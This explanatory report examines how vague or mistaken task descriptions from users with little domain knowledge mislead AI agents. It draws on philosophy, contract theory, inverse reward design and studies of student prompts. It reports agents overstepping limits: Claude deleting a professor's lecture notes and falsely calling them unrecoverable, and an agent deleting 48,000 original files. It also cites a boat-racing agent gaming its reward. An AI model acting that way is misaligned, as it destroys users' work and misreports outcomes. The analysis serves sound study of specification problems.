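# How mistaken task descriptions mislead AI agents: users with little domain knowledge and the problem of specifying intent

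## What must a task description tell an agent, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A task description is the text in which a user tells an AI agent what to do. The agent then works largely on its own, searching files, running programs or sending messages, and the user may see little besides the result. A user who knows little about the field can leave out what an expert would have mentioned, include false statements, or ask for the wrong thing. An agent that carries out such a description competently can still do damage, which can be hard to notice because the user who wrote the description usually also judges the result.

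### How a description reaches the agent

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for newcomers, a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop and lets it act through tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. Engineers call that software the harness, though some writers use "harness" only for the loop that runs the model and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". This report uses the broader sense, in which the harness is everything except the model.

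In a typical run, the harness first assembles a context, the text that the model reads before it produces anything. The context contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's task description. The model returns either a message or a tool call, such as a request to open a spreadsheet. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This cycle continues until the model treats the task as finished or the harness stops it. The harness also determines what the agent may do without permission and whether it can ask the user questions during the run.

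The model retains nothing between calls, so the context must include the user's purpose each time. Suppose the task description contains the sentence "same name means same person". The model reads it when planning the job, again when writing a rule for matching records, and again forty steps later when reporting that the job is done. Tool results may contradict the sentence, but the agent's loop has no dedicated step for checking it.

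On long jobs, the context can outgrow what the model can read at once, so the harness has to trim or summarise it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that it is difficult to know which parts later steps will need. A qualification that the user did write down can therefore be lost from the context partway through. Anthropic's remedy is to keep a complete log of the session outside the context, from which the agent can fetch earlier passages.

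Some task descriptions are used for more than one job. An agent definition, for example, sets an agent's role and rules, and people reuse it in every run. A reader commenting on the Hugging Face glossary compared it to a class in the programming language Java, a blueprint from which a program creates any number of instances. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keep standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* advises them to divide such material into a tree of files that load at the right time, instead of storing every known practice in one place. A mistake in an agent definition recurs in every run that loads it until somebody finds it.

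### Goal, context and constraints

A task description should be judged against the intended task, which is what the user would have specified with full knowledge of the goal, context and constraints. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on incomplete tasks, uses the same three-part division. The goal is the final state the user wants, including what the agent should deliver and what counts as finished. Context is what the agent needs to know to get there, such as which files, people or systems the job concerns and how to reach them. Constraints limit what the agent may do on the way, such as which records it must preserve or which steps need approval.

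For example, a club secretary may want the minutes of a meeting on the club's website. The goal is a readable document on the right page. The context includes which meeting it was, where the file is and how to log in. One constraint might be that a paragraph about a member's illness must be removed first.

The intended task is what the user would have asked for if they had known the relevant facts. It can differ from what they have in mind while typing, and can even conflict with what they would insist on if questioned on the spot. If the intended task were always what the user had in mind, a description could be badly worded but not mistaken.

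### Four faults

An omission is something the intended task requires but the description leaves out. For example, the secretary writes "publish the minutes" and does not mention the paragraph about the illness.

A task description is ambiguous when it has several reasonable readings. "The latest minutes" may mean the minutes of the most recent meeting or the most recent minutes that the committee has approved.

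A false premise is something untrue that the user states or takes for granted. The secretary writes "the committee approved these on Monday", but the committee postponed the matter.

A task description has the wrong framing when it misidentifies the problem and what would count as solving it. For example, a secretary might ask the agent to email the minutes to all members every month because nobody reads them online, when the actual problem is a broken link on the website.

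A constructed example shows all four in one request. A volunteer at a British charity looks after a list of 2,000 donors in which many names appear twice. In November 2026 she gives an agent access to the list and the charity's email account. She asks it to merge the duplicate donors, says that "same name means same person", and tells it to email each donor last year's total.

The rule about names is a false premise. Two donors are called Anna Kowalska, and one gave £40 while the other gave £300. The agent merges them into a single donor who gave £340, so one woman receives an email with the wrong total and the other receives no email.

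"Last year" could mean the calendar year 2025 or the last complete tax year, which in Britain ended on 5 April 2026. A gift made in February 2026 belongs in the total only if the phrase means the tax year. A donor who copies the wrong total onto a tax return will misreport his donations.

The description also omits a requirement. The charity has to keep the original records because it issues receipts from them, but the volunteer has never issued a receipt. If the agent merges rows in place, it overwrites the evidence of who gave what and when.

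The task description also gets the cause of the duplicates wrong. Most of them come from the program that imports payments, not from careless record-keeping. The program enters gifts twice, the second time under a new donor record. Merging the two records adds both copies of a £50 gift together, so the donor gets an email thanking him for £100, although each record showed the correct amount before the merge. The next import will create more duplicates anyway.

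If the volunteer had known all this, she would instead have asked the agent to trace the double entries to the import, remove the second entry for each gift from a working copy of the list, leave the originals alone, and send out totals for the tax year. The agent would have merged hardly any donors.

The evidence for each fault is in a different place. Anyone who knows that charities deal in tax years can see from the request alone that "last year" has two readings. Refuting the rule about names requires opening the list, where the two Anna Kowalskas have different addresses. There may be no hint about receipts in either the request or the list, and only the charity's treasurer may know about them. The faulty import can be discovered by asking why the names are doubled and noticing that the paired records hold gifts of the same amount on the same day. An agent that is good at spotting vague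 wording may still miss the other three faults.

### The right answer to the wrong problem

Wrong framing predates AI agents. Programmers who answer questions on forums call one common form of it the XY problem. According to xyproblem.info, a site devoted to the term, a user wants to do X, does not know how, and settles on Y as a way to do it. The user cannot do Y either, so asks for help with Y alone. The odd request puzzles the helpers, and it becomes clear only after much wasted effort that Y was never a suitable way to do X.

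The site's first example is a user who asks how to print the last three characters of a filename. A helper supplies the command, then asks what the user really wants, which turns out to be the file extension. Extensions are not always three letters long, so the requested command returns "peg" for "photo.jpeg". The user needed a slightly different command that takes everything after the last dot.

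In the second example, a user wants to change certain lines in the output of nmap, a tool that scans computers over a network and estimates which operating system they run. One suggestion is to run the scan without operating system detection. This would remove the lines from her screen, but she eventually explains that she wanted to stop other people from identifying her system, which they could still do.

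Statisticians call the same failure, seen from the answerer's side, an error of the third kind. The first kind is rejecting a true hypothesis, and the second is failing to reject a false one. Kimball (1957) added the third in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, defining it as "the error committed by giving the right answer to the wrong problem". He worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where scientists brought their data to statisticians for analysis, and he drew most of his cases from his own experience. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* later traced such errors to two of the faults described above, "ambiguously or incorrectly stated research aims".

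Kimball's first case resembles what happens when a novice instructs an agent. An engineer measuring particle sizes in a corrosion study knew very little about statistics, but had heard there were ways to estimate a distribution from a restricted sample. He showed a busy statistician nineteen figures, explained that his method could not detect particles smaller than 0.7, and asked how to estimate the mean and variance. The statistician handed him a paper on truncated normal distributions, which was the right reference for the question as the engineer had asked it.

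The engineer had let the particles settle in a liquid and recorded, at various times, what percentage of them exceeded a given diameter. The diameters followed from the times he had chosen, so the figures he brought were not a sample. The real data were the percentages, which he had not brought along, and they called for a different method, probit analysis, which fits a curve to percentages. The mistake came out only because one of his computed values fell far outside the range of a table in the paper. Kimball wrote that without that accident, it might have gone unnoticed indefinitely.

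### What it means to know little about the field

The engineer was presumably an expert in his own field, but domain knowledge is relative to the job. A user with little of it does not know which facts bear on the task and therefore cannot tell that any are missing. Someone who knows that a fact is relevant but does not have it to hand can say so, or leave a blank for the agent to fill. The volunteer with the donor list cannot leave a blank for the receipts, because she does not know that they are relevant.

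Another of Kimball's clients wanted to test whether two correlation coefficients, which measure how closely two quantities move together, were equal. He telephoned a statistician friend, who recommended a standard procedure. When the two later met at a seminar, it came out that both coefficients involved the same variable, measured on the same subjects. They were therefore not independent, as the procedure assumes. The client had become fairly adept with textbook methods, but he hadn't mentioned this detail because he didn't know it determined which test to use.

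In a third case the client volunteered the crucial fact in a form that hid its importance. A geneticist wanted to compare how strongly gamma rays and neutrons cause mutations, by comparing the slopes of two lines that relate mutations to dose. About 7 per cent of his neutron dose was really gamma radiation, so he "corrected" the doses by taking 7 per cent off and passed the corrected figures to a young statistician. The dose had shrunk, but the mutations he counted still included those that the gamma rays had caused. Kimball gives the proper model. If w is the uncorrected dose, g the effect of gamma rays and n the effect of neutrons, the proportion of mutations is

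a + g(0.07w) + n(0.93w),

where a is the level without radiation. Plotted against the corrected dose, 0.93w, this line has a slope of about n + 0.075g. The geneticist's figures thus credited neutrons with part of the effect of gamma rays, and the statistician's arithmetic, faultless in its own terms, passed the error on.

Kimball put most of the blame on the statistician, who only needed to ask what the correction was. He also listed reasons why clients explain too little, and one of them applies to people who instruct agents. A client who knows a little statistics may feel able to state the question without help. Partial knowledge can do more harm than none. Because the engineer half-remembered a fact about restricted samples, he could ask a precise, professional-sounding question about the wrong problem. If he had described his experiment and said he was lost, the statistician would have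 had a better chance of seeing what he needed.

### Faults in the description and faults in execution

Many bad results have nothing to do with the task description. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported that in early November 2026 Claude deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. According to a Polish article, PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), Baude had asked it to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, he found a message from Claude saying that it had deleted the files by accident and that they could not be restored. They were in fact still stored on Dropbox, the file storage service.

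To tell whether a fault lies in the description or the execution, we can ask what would have happened if the agent had done only what the description asked for, on its ordinary reading. Baude would have had his old notes with new page numbers, which is what he wanted, so the fault lay in the execution. The volunteer would have had strangers' records merged, gifts duplicated and no records for receipts, so the fault lay in her description. Whoever applies this test has to check the files themselves, not the agent's account of them. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its guidance on evaluating agents, where an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

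An omission is best counted as a fault in the description only when a competent person could not be expected to fill it in unasked. Baude apparently never told Claude to leave the syllabus alone, but any assistant knows that renumbering pages does not involve deleting other documents. An assistant new to the charity, however, could not be expected to know that receipts depend on the original rows, so leaving that out is a fault in the description. If every omission counted, every accident would be the user's fault, because no request lists everything the agent should not destroy.

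The cause of the deletions in Baude's case is still unclear. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, noted that neither the version of Claude nor the interface it used is public. The agent may have misread the instruction, a file-handling tool may have had a bug, or the agent's permissions may have been wider than Baude intended. All three would be faults outside the task description, but they would need different repairs.

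Cross also relayed an unverified account from September 2026 in which the two sorts of fault are harder to separate. A developer told a Claude Code agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 original files in 103 seconds. The reported cause was a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead into another, so that the originals appeared to be within the agent's permitted area. The developer had plainly stated the constraint that mattered, and the agent broke it. But the instruction also depended on the copy and the original being separate, and if the account is right, they were not.

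## Why can no instruction say everything its author wants?

The order "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original" depended on a condition that the developer had not written down. All instructions depend on unwritten conditions, and philosophers and lawyers explained why long before AI agents existed. Their explanation applies to experts as well as novices.

### An order to show the children a game

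In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines someone telling him, "Shew the children a game." He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order. The speaker need not have thought about dice at all for his objection to be fair, and he isn't changing the order afterwards by objecting.

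The argument can be put in three steps:

1. A person who gives an order has considered only a limited number of cases.
2. The order rules out some cases that the person never considered, such as gambling with dice.
3. So what the order rules out cannot be a list that the person had in mind.

If this is right, the speaker could not complete the order by writing down everything he was thinking, because he was not thinking about dice.

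A speaker who has a general rule in mind, such as "a game suitable for children", can exclude dice without a list, but Wittgenstein's remarks on the word "game" suggest that the rule may not settle every case. Board games, card games and ball games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities, which he calls family resemblances, and people use the word well without a boundary. If someone else drew a sharp boundary, he writes, he could not acknowledge it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. "Suitable for children" has no sharp boundary either, and the speaker would probably have to decide whether it allows poker for matchsticks when the question came up.

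Wittgenstein doesn't consider this vagueness a defect of language. If someone in a city square points and says "Stand roughly there", the order is usable, and the speaker can set an exact boundary later if some special purpose requires it. The vagueness causes trouble mainly when the speaker and the listener have different ideas of what would be an odd way to follow the order.

### Why adding words does not finish the job

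In *Legal and Political Hermeneutics*, a treatise on how to interpret laws and other texts, Lieber (1839) argues that adding detail to an instruction creates a need for more detail. In his example, a housekeeper hands a servant some money and says, "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber counts eight things that she means but does not say, including that the money is for the meat and is not a present, that the servant should buy the kind of meat the household normally uses for soup, that he should go to the usual butcher or a convenient stall, and that he should bring back the change. If she had listed all eight, Lieber says, each would have called for further specifications. The servant would need to know, for example, what to do if the usual butcher had only poor meat. Lieber compares the attempt to nursery stories about a pedant who starves because he is so anxious to speak with absolute clearness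 that he never manages to ask for food.

Lieber thought that piling up specifications made laws more obscure, and his editor added an English case. In 1838 a boiler exploded on a Thames steamer and killed a fireman. The coroner's jury described the accident in detail, down to ten gallons of scalding water and half a bushel of burning cinders. The court still found two fatal defects. The jury had not given the time of the explosion, and its statement that the man "instantly died" did not fix the time of his death.

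In the philosophy of language, *Literal meaning* (Searle, 1979) argues against the view that a sentence has a literal meaning independent of any context. *The Limits of Expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) quotes two of Searle's examples. A customer who orders steak with fried potatoes takes it for granted that the waiter will not encase the steak in concrete or deliver it to the customer's house. Someone told to cut the grass disobeys if they stab it with a knife, and someone told to cut a cake disobeys if they run over it with a lawnmower, although "cut" has its ordinary meaning in both orders.

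Searle uses the term "background assumptions" for what speakers take for granted. Recanati draws out three properties of them. First, every utterance depends on an indefinite number of them. Second, changing them changes what counts as obeying. If a firm sells lawn in strips to customers in a hurry, for example, slicing the grass with a blade might be what an order to cut it requires. Third, nobody can write them into the sentence without relying on further assumptions that readers need to understand the new words. Lieber makes this third point about the soupmeat.

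The strongest opposition to this conclusion came from Searle's own earlier principle of expressibility, that speakers can say whatever they can mean. The linguist Jerrold Katz held much the same view, and thought that people leave things to context mainly to save words. Searle denied that background assumptions threaten the principle, but Recanati thinks they do threaten it on its natural reading. He also describes a weaker reading that they don't threaten, in which speakers can always say outright what they would otherwise have hinted at, although what they say still depends on the background.

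People who write task descriptions can close any particular gap once somebody has noticed it, by adding "no gambling" or "keep the original rows", but they can't close all the gaps in advance.

Orders nevertheless succeed every day. Eskridge (1995) argues in *Fetch Some Soupmeat* that the order in the title seems straightforward because the housekeeper and the servant share assumptions, and because those assumptions hold as the servant carries it out. Both conditions can fail when a novice instructs an agent. Lieber's editor mentions a lease in which a court took a "thousand" rabbits to mean twelve hundred. A newcomer who copied the word into her own lease would have meant a literal thousand, but a reader who knew the custom would have assumed twelve hundred, so the two would not have shared an assumption. The second condition failed for the volunteer with the donor list, whose assumption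 about names did not hold for that list, though her rule would have been a reasonable shortcut on many small ones.

The volunteer is also less likely than the speakers in the philosophers' examples to notice that the result is wrong. Wittgenstein's speaker recognises at once that he didn't mean dice, and Searle's customer would notice the concrete, but the volunteer would probably be pleased with a list in which every name appeared once.

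### Knowledge that people cannot put into words, and wants that form late

Authors leave out some things they know well because they cannot put them into words. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." He could ride a bicycle but could not explain how he kept his balance. Wittgenstein had compared knowing how high Mont Blanc is, how people use the word "game", and how a clarinet sounds. If it surprises us that someone can know something and be unable to say it, he suggests, we are thinking of cases like the mountain's height.

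A single task description can involve all three. The charity's password is like the height of Mont Blanc, since someone who knows it can write it down. What counts as a duplicate donor is closer to the word "game", and the right tone for a letter to a recently widowed donor is closer to the clarinet. An experienced fundraiser might be unable to describe that tone but still reject a letter that gets it wrong. A novice has less tacit knowledge to leave out of the description, but also less to use when checking the agent's work.

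In other cases, authors have not yet formed the want when they write the instruction. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, described social problems such as poverty and crime as "wicked", meaning that nobody can fully define them before starting to solve them. Planners learn what the problem is by considering possible remedies, and different remedies reveal different problems.

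Something similar happens on a much smaller scale when people judge text from language models. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) built EvalGen, a tool that helps users write criteria for grading a model's outputs and turn those criteria into automatic checks. They found that users need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria, a circularity they named criteria drift. Some criteria even seemed to depend on the particular outputs a user had seen.

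This complicates the idea of an intended task, which assumes that full knowledge leads to one answer. Suppose a fundraiser would come to want brevity after first reading a chatty draft, but warmth after first reading a curt one. There are then two intended tasks, and the agent's first draft helps decide between them. This matters a good deal for an appeal letter or a website, but hardly at all for the donor totals, because a donor gave either £50 or £100 regardless of what anyone has read.

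### Do users know what they want?

In *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that most machine learning work treats users as oracles who know exactly what they want, so that the system only has to work out what that is. The title refers to the 1940 film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse, as a sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room. They define a Fantasia interaction as a failure of coordination in which the system commits to a concrete interpretation of a prompt that may be only "an early, evolving signal of the user's intent".

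One account gives three reasons why people's instructions leave out some of what they want. First, people prefer quick results to slow planning and fall back on simple rules of thumb when a task is complicated. Second, they have an incomplete picture of how an AI system could help, so they may trust it to supply goals they never stated, or ask for a finished draft because it does not occur to them to ask for help planning one. Third, much of what they want is tacit.

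The resulting failures also come in three kinds, which can overlap. In premature execution, the system does the work before the user has worked out what she wants, and she then spends the saved time on corrections. In false satisfaction, the user is content with a result that does not serve her longer-term goals, as when a burnt-out person asks for productivity tips, gets some good ones and remains burnt out. In anchoring, the first output restricts what the user considers next. For example, every later version of an applicant's personal statement resembles the first draft.

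The work is a position paper that draws on behavioural research by others. Its own test is a qualitative look at how two existing methods for training models to ask questions handle realistic conversations. It therefore gives reasons to expect Fantasia interactions but does not estimate how common they are. False satisfaction would be especially hard to count because the user is, by definition, content. Someone else would have to judge that she shouldn't be, which raises the question of whose wishes should prevail.

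The diagnosis also fits some mistaken users better than others. It fits the burnt-out worker, who framed the request wrongly and might discover this by reflecting. But the volunteer already knew that she wanted one record and one correct total for each donor. Reflecting on her goals would not have revealed that the import program was entering gifts twice, because finding that out required looking at the records. Treating users as oracles assumes both that they know what they want and that they know the facts on which their instructions rest. Jo and colleagues mainly challenge the first assumption.

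### The literal-minded machine

Stories about wishes that are granted literally and defeat their own purpose are much older than computers. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, but did not mean to include his food or his family. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, applied such stories to machines in a 1960 *Science* article. He warned that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

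Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) describes an imaginary device that brings about any outcome its owner specifies. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he wishes for her to be outside it, far away. The gas main explodes and hurls her body clear. He can add that she must be alive, but that still allows terrible injuries, and each further clause leaves another gap. This is the same regress as Lieber's, except that the device lacks the good faith that lets a servant stop it. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it includes everything the owner values.

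*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) approached the problem through economics and law. It considered reinforcement learning systems, which learn to maximize a numerical reward that a designer defines. OpenAI had rewarded one such system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle around targets that gave points and never finished the race.

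Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a designer who writes a reward to an employer who writes a contract. Economists agree that nobody can routinely write an ideal contract, which would fix the worker's pay for every action in every possible state of the world. People fail to think of every contingency, or find it too expensive to identify them all and draft terms. Some conditions are impossible to describe unambiguously or to verify. Sometimes the parties prefer to leave a gap and settle it when they know more. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Reward designers face the same obstacles, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

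Their central example, borrowed from earlier work on AI accidents, is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. One day there is a vase of water in its path. Because its reward counts only boxes, the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker on a contract that pays only for boxes would walk around the vase. She could be charged for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed, and she knows that any court or colleague would treat "don't break things" as part of the agreement. Lawyers call this an implied term. Law and custom fill the gaps in the contract, and both parties could rely on that when they made it.

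If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured people, the worker should perhaps break the vase, unless it is sacred to the people she is trying to help. Instead of proposing a rule about vases, the paper conjectures that any robust solution will need a way for the machine to consult norms outside its reward, as the worker does.

Language models have changed the example somewhat since 2018, because they are trained on a great deal of human writing, which mentions many vases and may cover charity bookkeeping better than the volunteer understands it. A model could supply "keep the original records" as an implied term that she wouldn't know to include, though how often agents do so needs to be measured. But implied terms come from what is generally true of a trade, so they could not have revealed that this particular charity's import program was faulty.

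Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount another finding from contract theory, by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, about jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the work. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they do more test preparation and less of the teaching that is hard to measure, so the school may do better with a fixed salary. By analogy, a user who adds one checkable requirement to a vague description can make the result worse. If the volunteer had added "no name may appear twice", the agent could have met that requirement only by merging the two Anna Kowalskas.

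### Treating the stated objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically how a machine could also treat a stated objective as a clue to the true one. A designer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that will travel over terrain with lawns and dirt paths. She tells it to reach its target quickly and keep off the grass. She has not thought about lava, so her reward contains no penalty for it, and a robot that maximises the reward as written may drive into lava. But in the lava-free places Alice had in mind, a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour, so her choice is no evidence that she considers lava harmless.

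The method has three steps. It first assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a reward the better the resulting behaviour is, by her true standards, in the situations she has in mind. It then reverses this with Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a clue given a cause into the probability of a cause given the clue:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true objective, w̃ is the stated objective, and M̃ is the set of situations the designer considered. P(w) is how probable the candidate was beforehand. φ̃ lists what happens, on average, when the robot follows the stated objective in those situations, and w·φ̃ is the score of those results under w. β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the objectives she could have stated, and it keeps a candidate from becoming more probable just because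 it scores everything highly. In the last step, the robot chooses a plan that does well even under whichever plausible candidate scores it lowest.

We can apply the same calculation to the rule "same name means same person". Suppose the volunteer formed it while thinking of a short list she knows well, on which three names appear twice, and both entries for each name belong to the same person. She could have told the agent either to merge entries with the same name or to merge nothing. She might want one of three things, all equally probable at the start. If she wants as few rows as possible, each row removed earns 1 point. If she wants one record per person, each row removed earns 1 point, but merging two strangers loses 10. If she wants to keep every record, each row removed loses 1 point. Merging nothing always scores 0, and β is 1.

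| What she may want | Score for merging the three pairs | Probability that she would then order a merge | Probability of this want, given that she did |
|---|---|---|---|
| As few rows as possible | 3 | e³/(e³ + 1) = 0.953 | 49% |
| One record per person | 3 | e³/(e³ + 1) = 0.953 | 49% |
| Every record kept | −3 | e⁻³/(e⁻³ + 1) = 0.047 | 2% |

Her instruction is strong evidence that she wants duplicates merged, but it gives no evidence about whether she would mind merging different people who share a name, because the list she had in mind contained no such people. When the agent finds two Anna Kowalskas at different addresses, merging them scores 1, −9 or −1, depending on what she wants, with an average of about −3.9. Leaving them separate scores 0, so the agent should do that and ask her.

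The result depends heavily on which cases the agent thinks she considered, and the more it thinks she foresaw, the more confidently it carries out her mistake. Suppose it assumes that she also had the Kowalskas in mind when she wrote the rule. Someone who wanted one record per person would then have been very unlikely to order the merge, since it would have scored 4 − 10 = −6. The probability that she wants one record per person therefore falls from 49 per cent to about a quarter of one per cent, the average score for merging the Kowalskas rises to about 0.9, and the agent merges them.

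Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps contained dirt and grass but no lava, which covered 5 per cent of the test maps. Robots that took the reward literally drove into the lava far more often than robots that used inverse reward design. The method still helped when the robot received only noisy sensor readings and had no label for lava. It did less well when the designer's reward relied on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains, which could mistake lava for the target. The researchers acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unforeseen will also avoid unforeseen benefits, such as a pot of gold.

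Two of the method's assumptions matter for users who know little about the field. The first is that the true objective, or something close to it, is among the candidates. If no candidate includes keeping records for receipts, the method cannot infer that the user wants them kept. The second is that the designer's errors are independent of each other, whereas a false belief produces the same mistake every time it applies. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), states the underlying assumption that the designer knows the true reward "implicitly". Inverse reward design thus suits an author who knows what she wants but has not foreseen every situation. It suits Kimball's geneticist much less well, because he had considered the doses in question and corrected them wrongly, so the method would count his error as evidence of what he wanted.

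### When reading less into the human's behaviour is safer

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that a machine can do better by interpreting people more literally, despite the examples of Midas and the lava, although the paper uses "literal" in a special sense.

"Literal or Pedagogic Human?" considers a robot that has to learn an objective by watching a person who knows it. A literal human simply pursues the objective, while a pedagogic human chooses actions that will teach it to the robot. Suppose the robot does not know whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human may take either the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic human will walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes that people are literal, concludes that grass may well be forbidden. A pedagogic robot, which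 assumes that people are teaching, becomes almost certain of it, since a teacher would otherwise have used the grass. If the person was not trying to teach, the pedagogic robot's conclusion is far too strong.

The theorem concerns games in which human and robot receive the same payoff, U. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic pair. Milli and Dragan assume that each robot responds in the best possible way to the kind of human it expects, and that the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. Then

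U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second is the assumption that H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. The third holds because no robot does better with H₀ than R₀ does. So a robot that misjudges the human does at least as well by treating a teacher as literal as by treating a literal person as a teacher.

Milli and Dragan then used recordings from an earlier experiment in which sixty people moved through coloured grids. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player points, which made eight possible objectives, and the robots had to guess the right one from a person's path. Some participants played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would study their moves. The pedagogic robot did worst with people playing for themselves, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, the literal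 robot guessed slightly better even with people trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the reason was that only 70 per cent of the people trying to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to about 90 per cent, which was still higher than the literal robot's. People must therefore also have departed from the model in ways the researchers had not identified. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's moves more accurately did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model that better predicts what people do can be worse for working out what they want.

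This is a reason not to read too much into how a novice words a task description. The volunteer didn't ask the agent to keep the original rows because the matter had never occurred to her. An agent that assumes she communicates carefully may conclude that she didn't want them kept. It should draw only a weak conclusion from her silence, as the literal robot does from the walk on the pavement.

Milli and Dragan's literal robot treats a person's behaviour as evidence, applies Bayes' rule and remains uncertain about her objective. It does not assume that she chose her behaviour to send a message. The theorem therefore does not support treating an instruction as the complete statement of what someone wants, as the literal robot in Lavaland did when it maximised the reward exactly as Alice wrote it.

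The theorem also does not settle how an agent should handle users who are mistaken. In the grid experiments, everyone knew which colours were safe. The proof is more general, and H₀ could be a person with false beliefs, with the payoff measured by what she would want if she knew better. But R₀ would then be the best response to that person, so it would already allow correctly for her errors. An agent that mistakes a novice for someone who knows her field is neither R₀ nor R₁, so the ranking does not apply to it. To allow correctly for a novice's errors, the agent would need a realistic model of the mistakes novices make.

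## What mistakes do people make when they do not know the field?

A realistic model of novices' mistakes has to be based on observing novices at work. Researchers have studied beginning programmers especially closely. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,749 prompts in which 80 students, who had completed exactly one programming course, told a language model what program to write.

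### What beginning programmers leave out

Each student worked on eight of 48 problems typical of a first programming course. The screen showed the name of a small program, its inputs, and three to five examples of correct results. The student described the program in English, a model wrote code from the description, and the platform ran the code on the examples. If the code failed, the student could revise the description or give up.

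In a problem called total_bill, the program has to calculate the cost of a basket of groceries with sales tax. One student wrote that it should multiply the second and third entries for each item, which are the quantity and the price, then add the results and multiply the sum by one plus the tax rate. The arithmetic is right, but the code failed because the student had not mentioned rounding. In the first example, the basket costs 14.43 and 7 per cent tax raises that to 15.4401, but the expected answer was 15.44. After seeing the failure, the student added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and the new code passed. The other two examples would not have exposed the omission, because those bills come to whole cents without rounding.

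Lucchetti and colleagues compared two explanations for such failures. Students might give the model all the facts but use the wrong vocabulary, or they might not realise which facts it needs. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) reported in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* that the students tended to blame their wording.

To test the first explanation, the researchers changed only the vocabulary of the prompts. They marked every reference to twelve programming concepts, such as lists, loops and returning a value. They then ran 65 experiments, each of which replaced the terms for one concept with an alternative that students use, such as "whole number" for "integer". Putting in the standard term brought no statistically reliable improvement to failing prompts, which is evidence against poor vocabulary as the cause of the failures. Some non-standard terms did lower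 the success rate. Several of these misdescribe the task because they mean something else to a programmer. For example, a "set" is a different kind of object from a "list", and a program that "prints" a value does not necessarily "return" it.

For the second explanation, experienced teachers listed the facts that a description of each problem needs, usually three to six. The researchers call these facts clues. They traced 303 sequences of attempts and recorded which clues each revision added, dropped or reworded. Final descriptions with every clue succeeded 86 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for those missing at least one. The 40 per cent overstates how well incomplete descriptions work, because in most of these successes the program's name revealed the missing fact, the code happened to work without it, or the student had copied the expected answers into the description.

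This second comparison is weaker evidence than the vocabulary experiments, because the researchers did not add the missing clues to failing prompts and test the results. Students who include every clue may also write more clearly in other ways. But the students' revisions also suggest that missing clues matter. Many students got stuck in cycles, editing a description and getting code that failed in a way they had already seen. Sequences with such a cycle succeeded 30 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the others. A clue was missing in 90 per cent of the edits within cycles, yet three-quarters of the edits only reworded existing clues or adjusted their detail. Of the 44 sequences that escaped from a cycle, 33 did so by adding a clue or giving more detail about one, and only seven by a trivial edit.

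One student never solved total_bill. The student's first description left out two facts, one of them about rounding. The student made a trivial change in the second attempt, and in the third elaborated on the structure of the grocery list, which the description already covered well. The fourth attempt added the other missing fact, but the student then gave up, although many others succeeded from the same position by mentioning rounding. Many students went in circles, perhaps because they believed their wording was at fault and so kept changing it.

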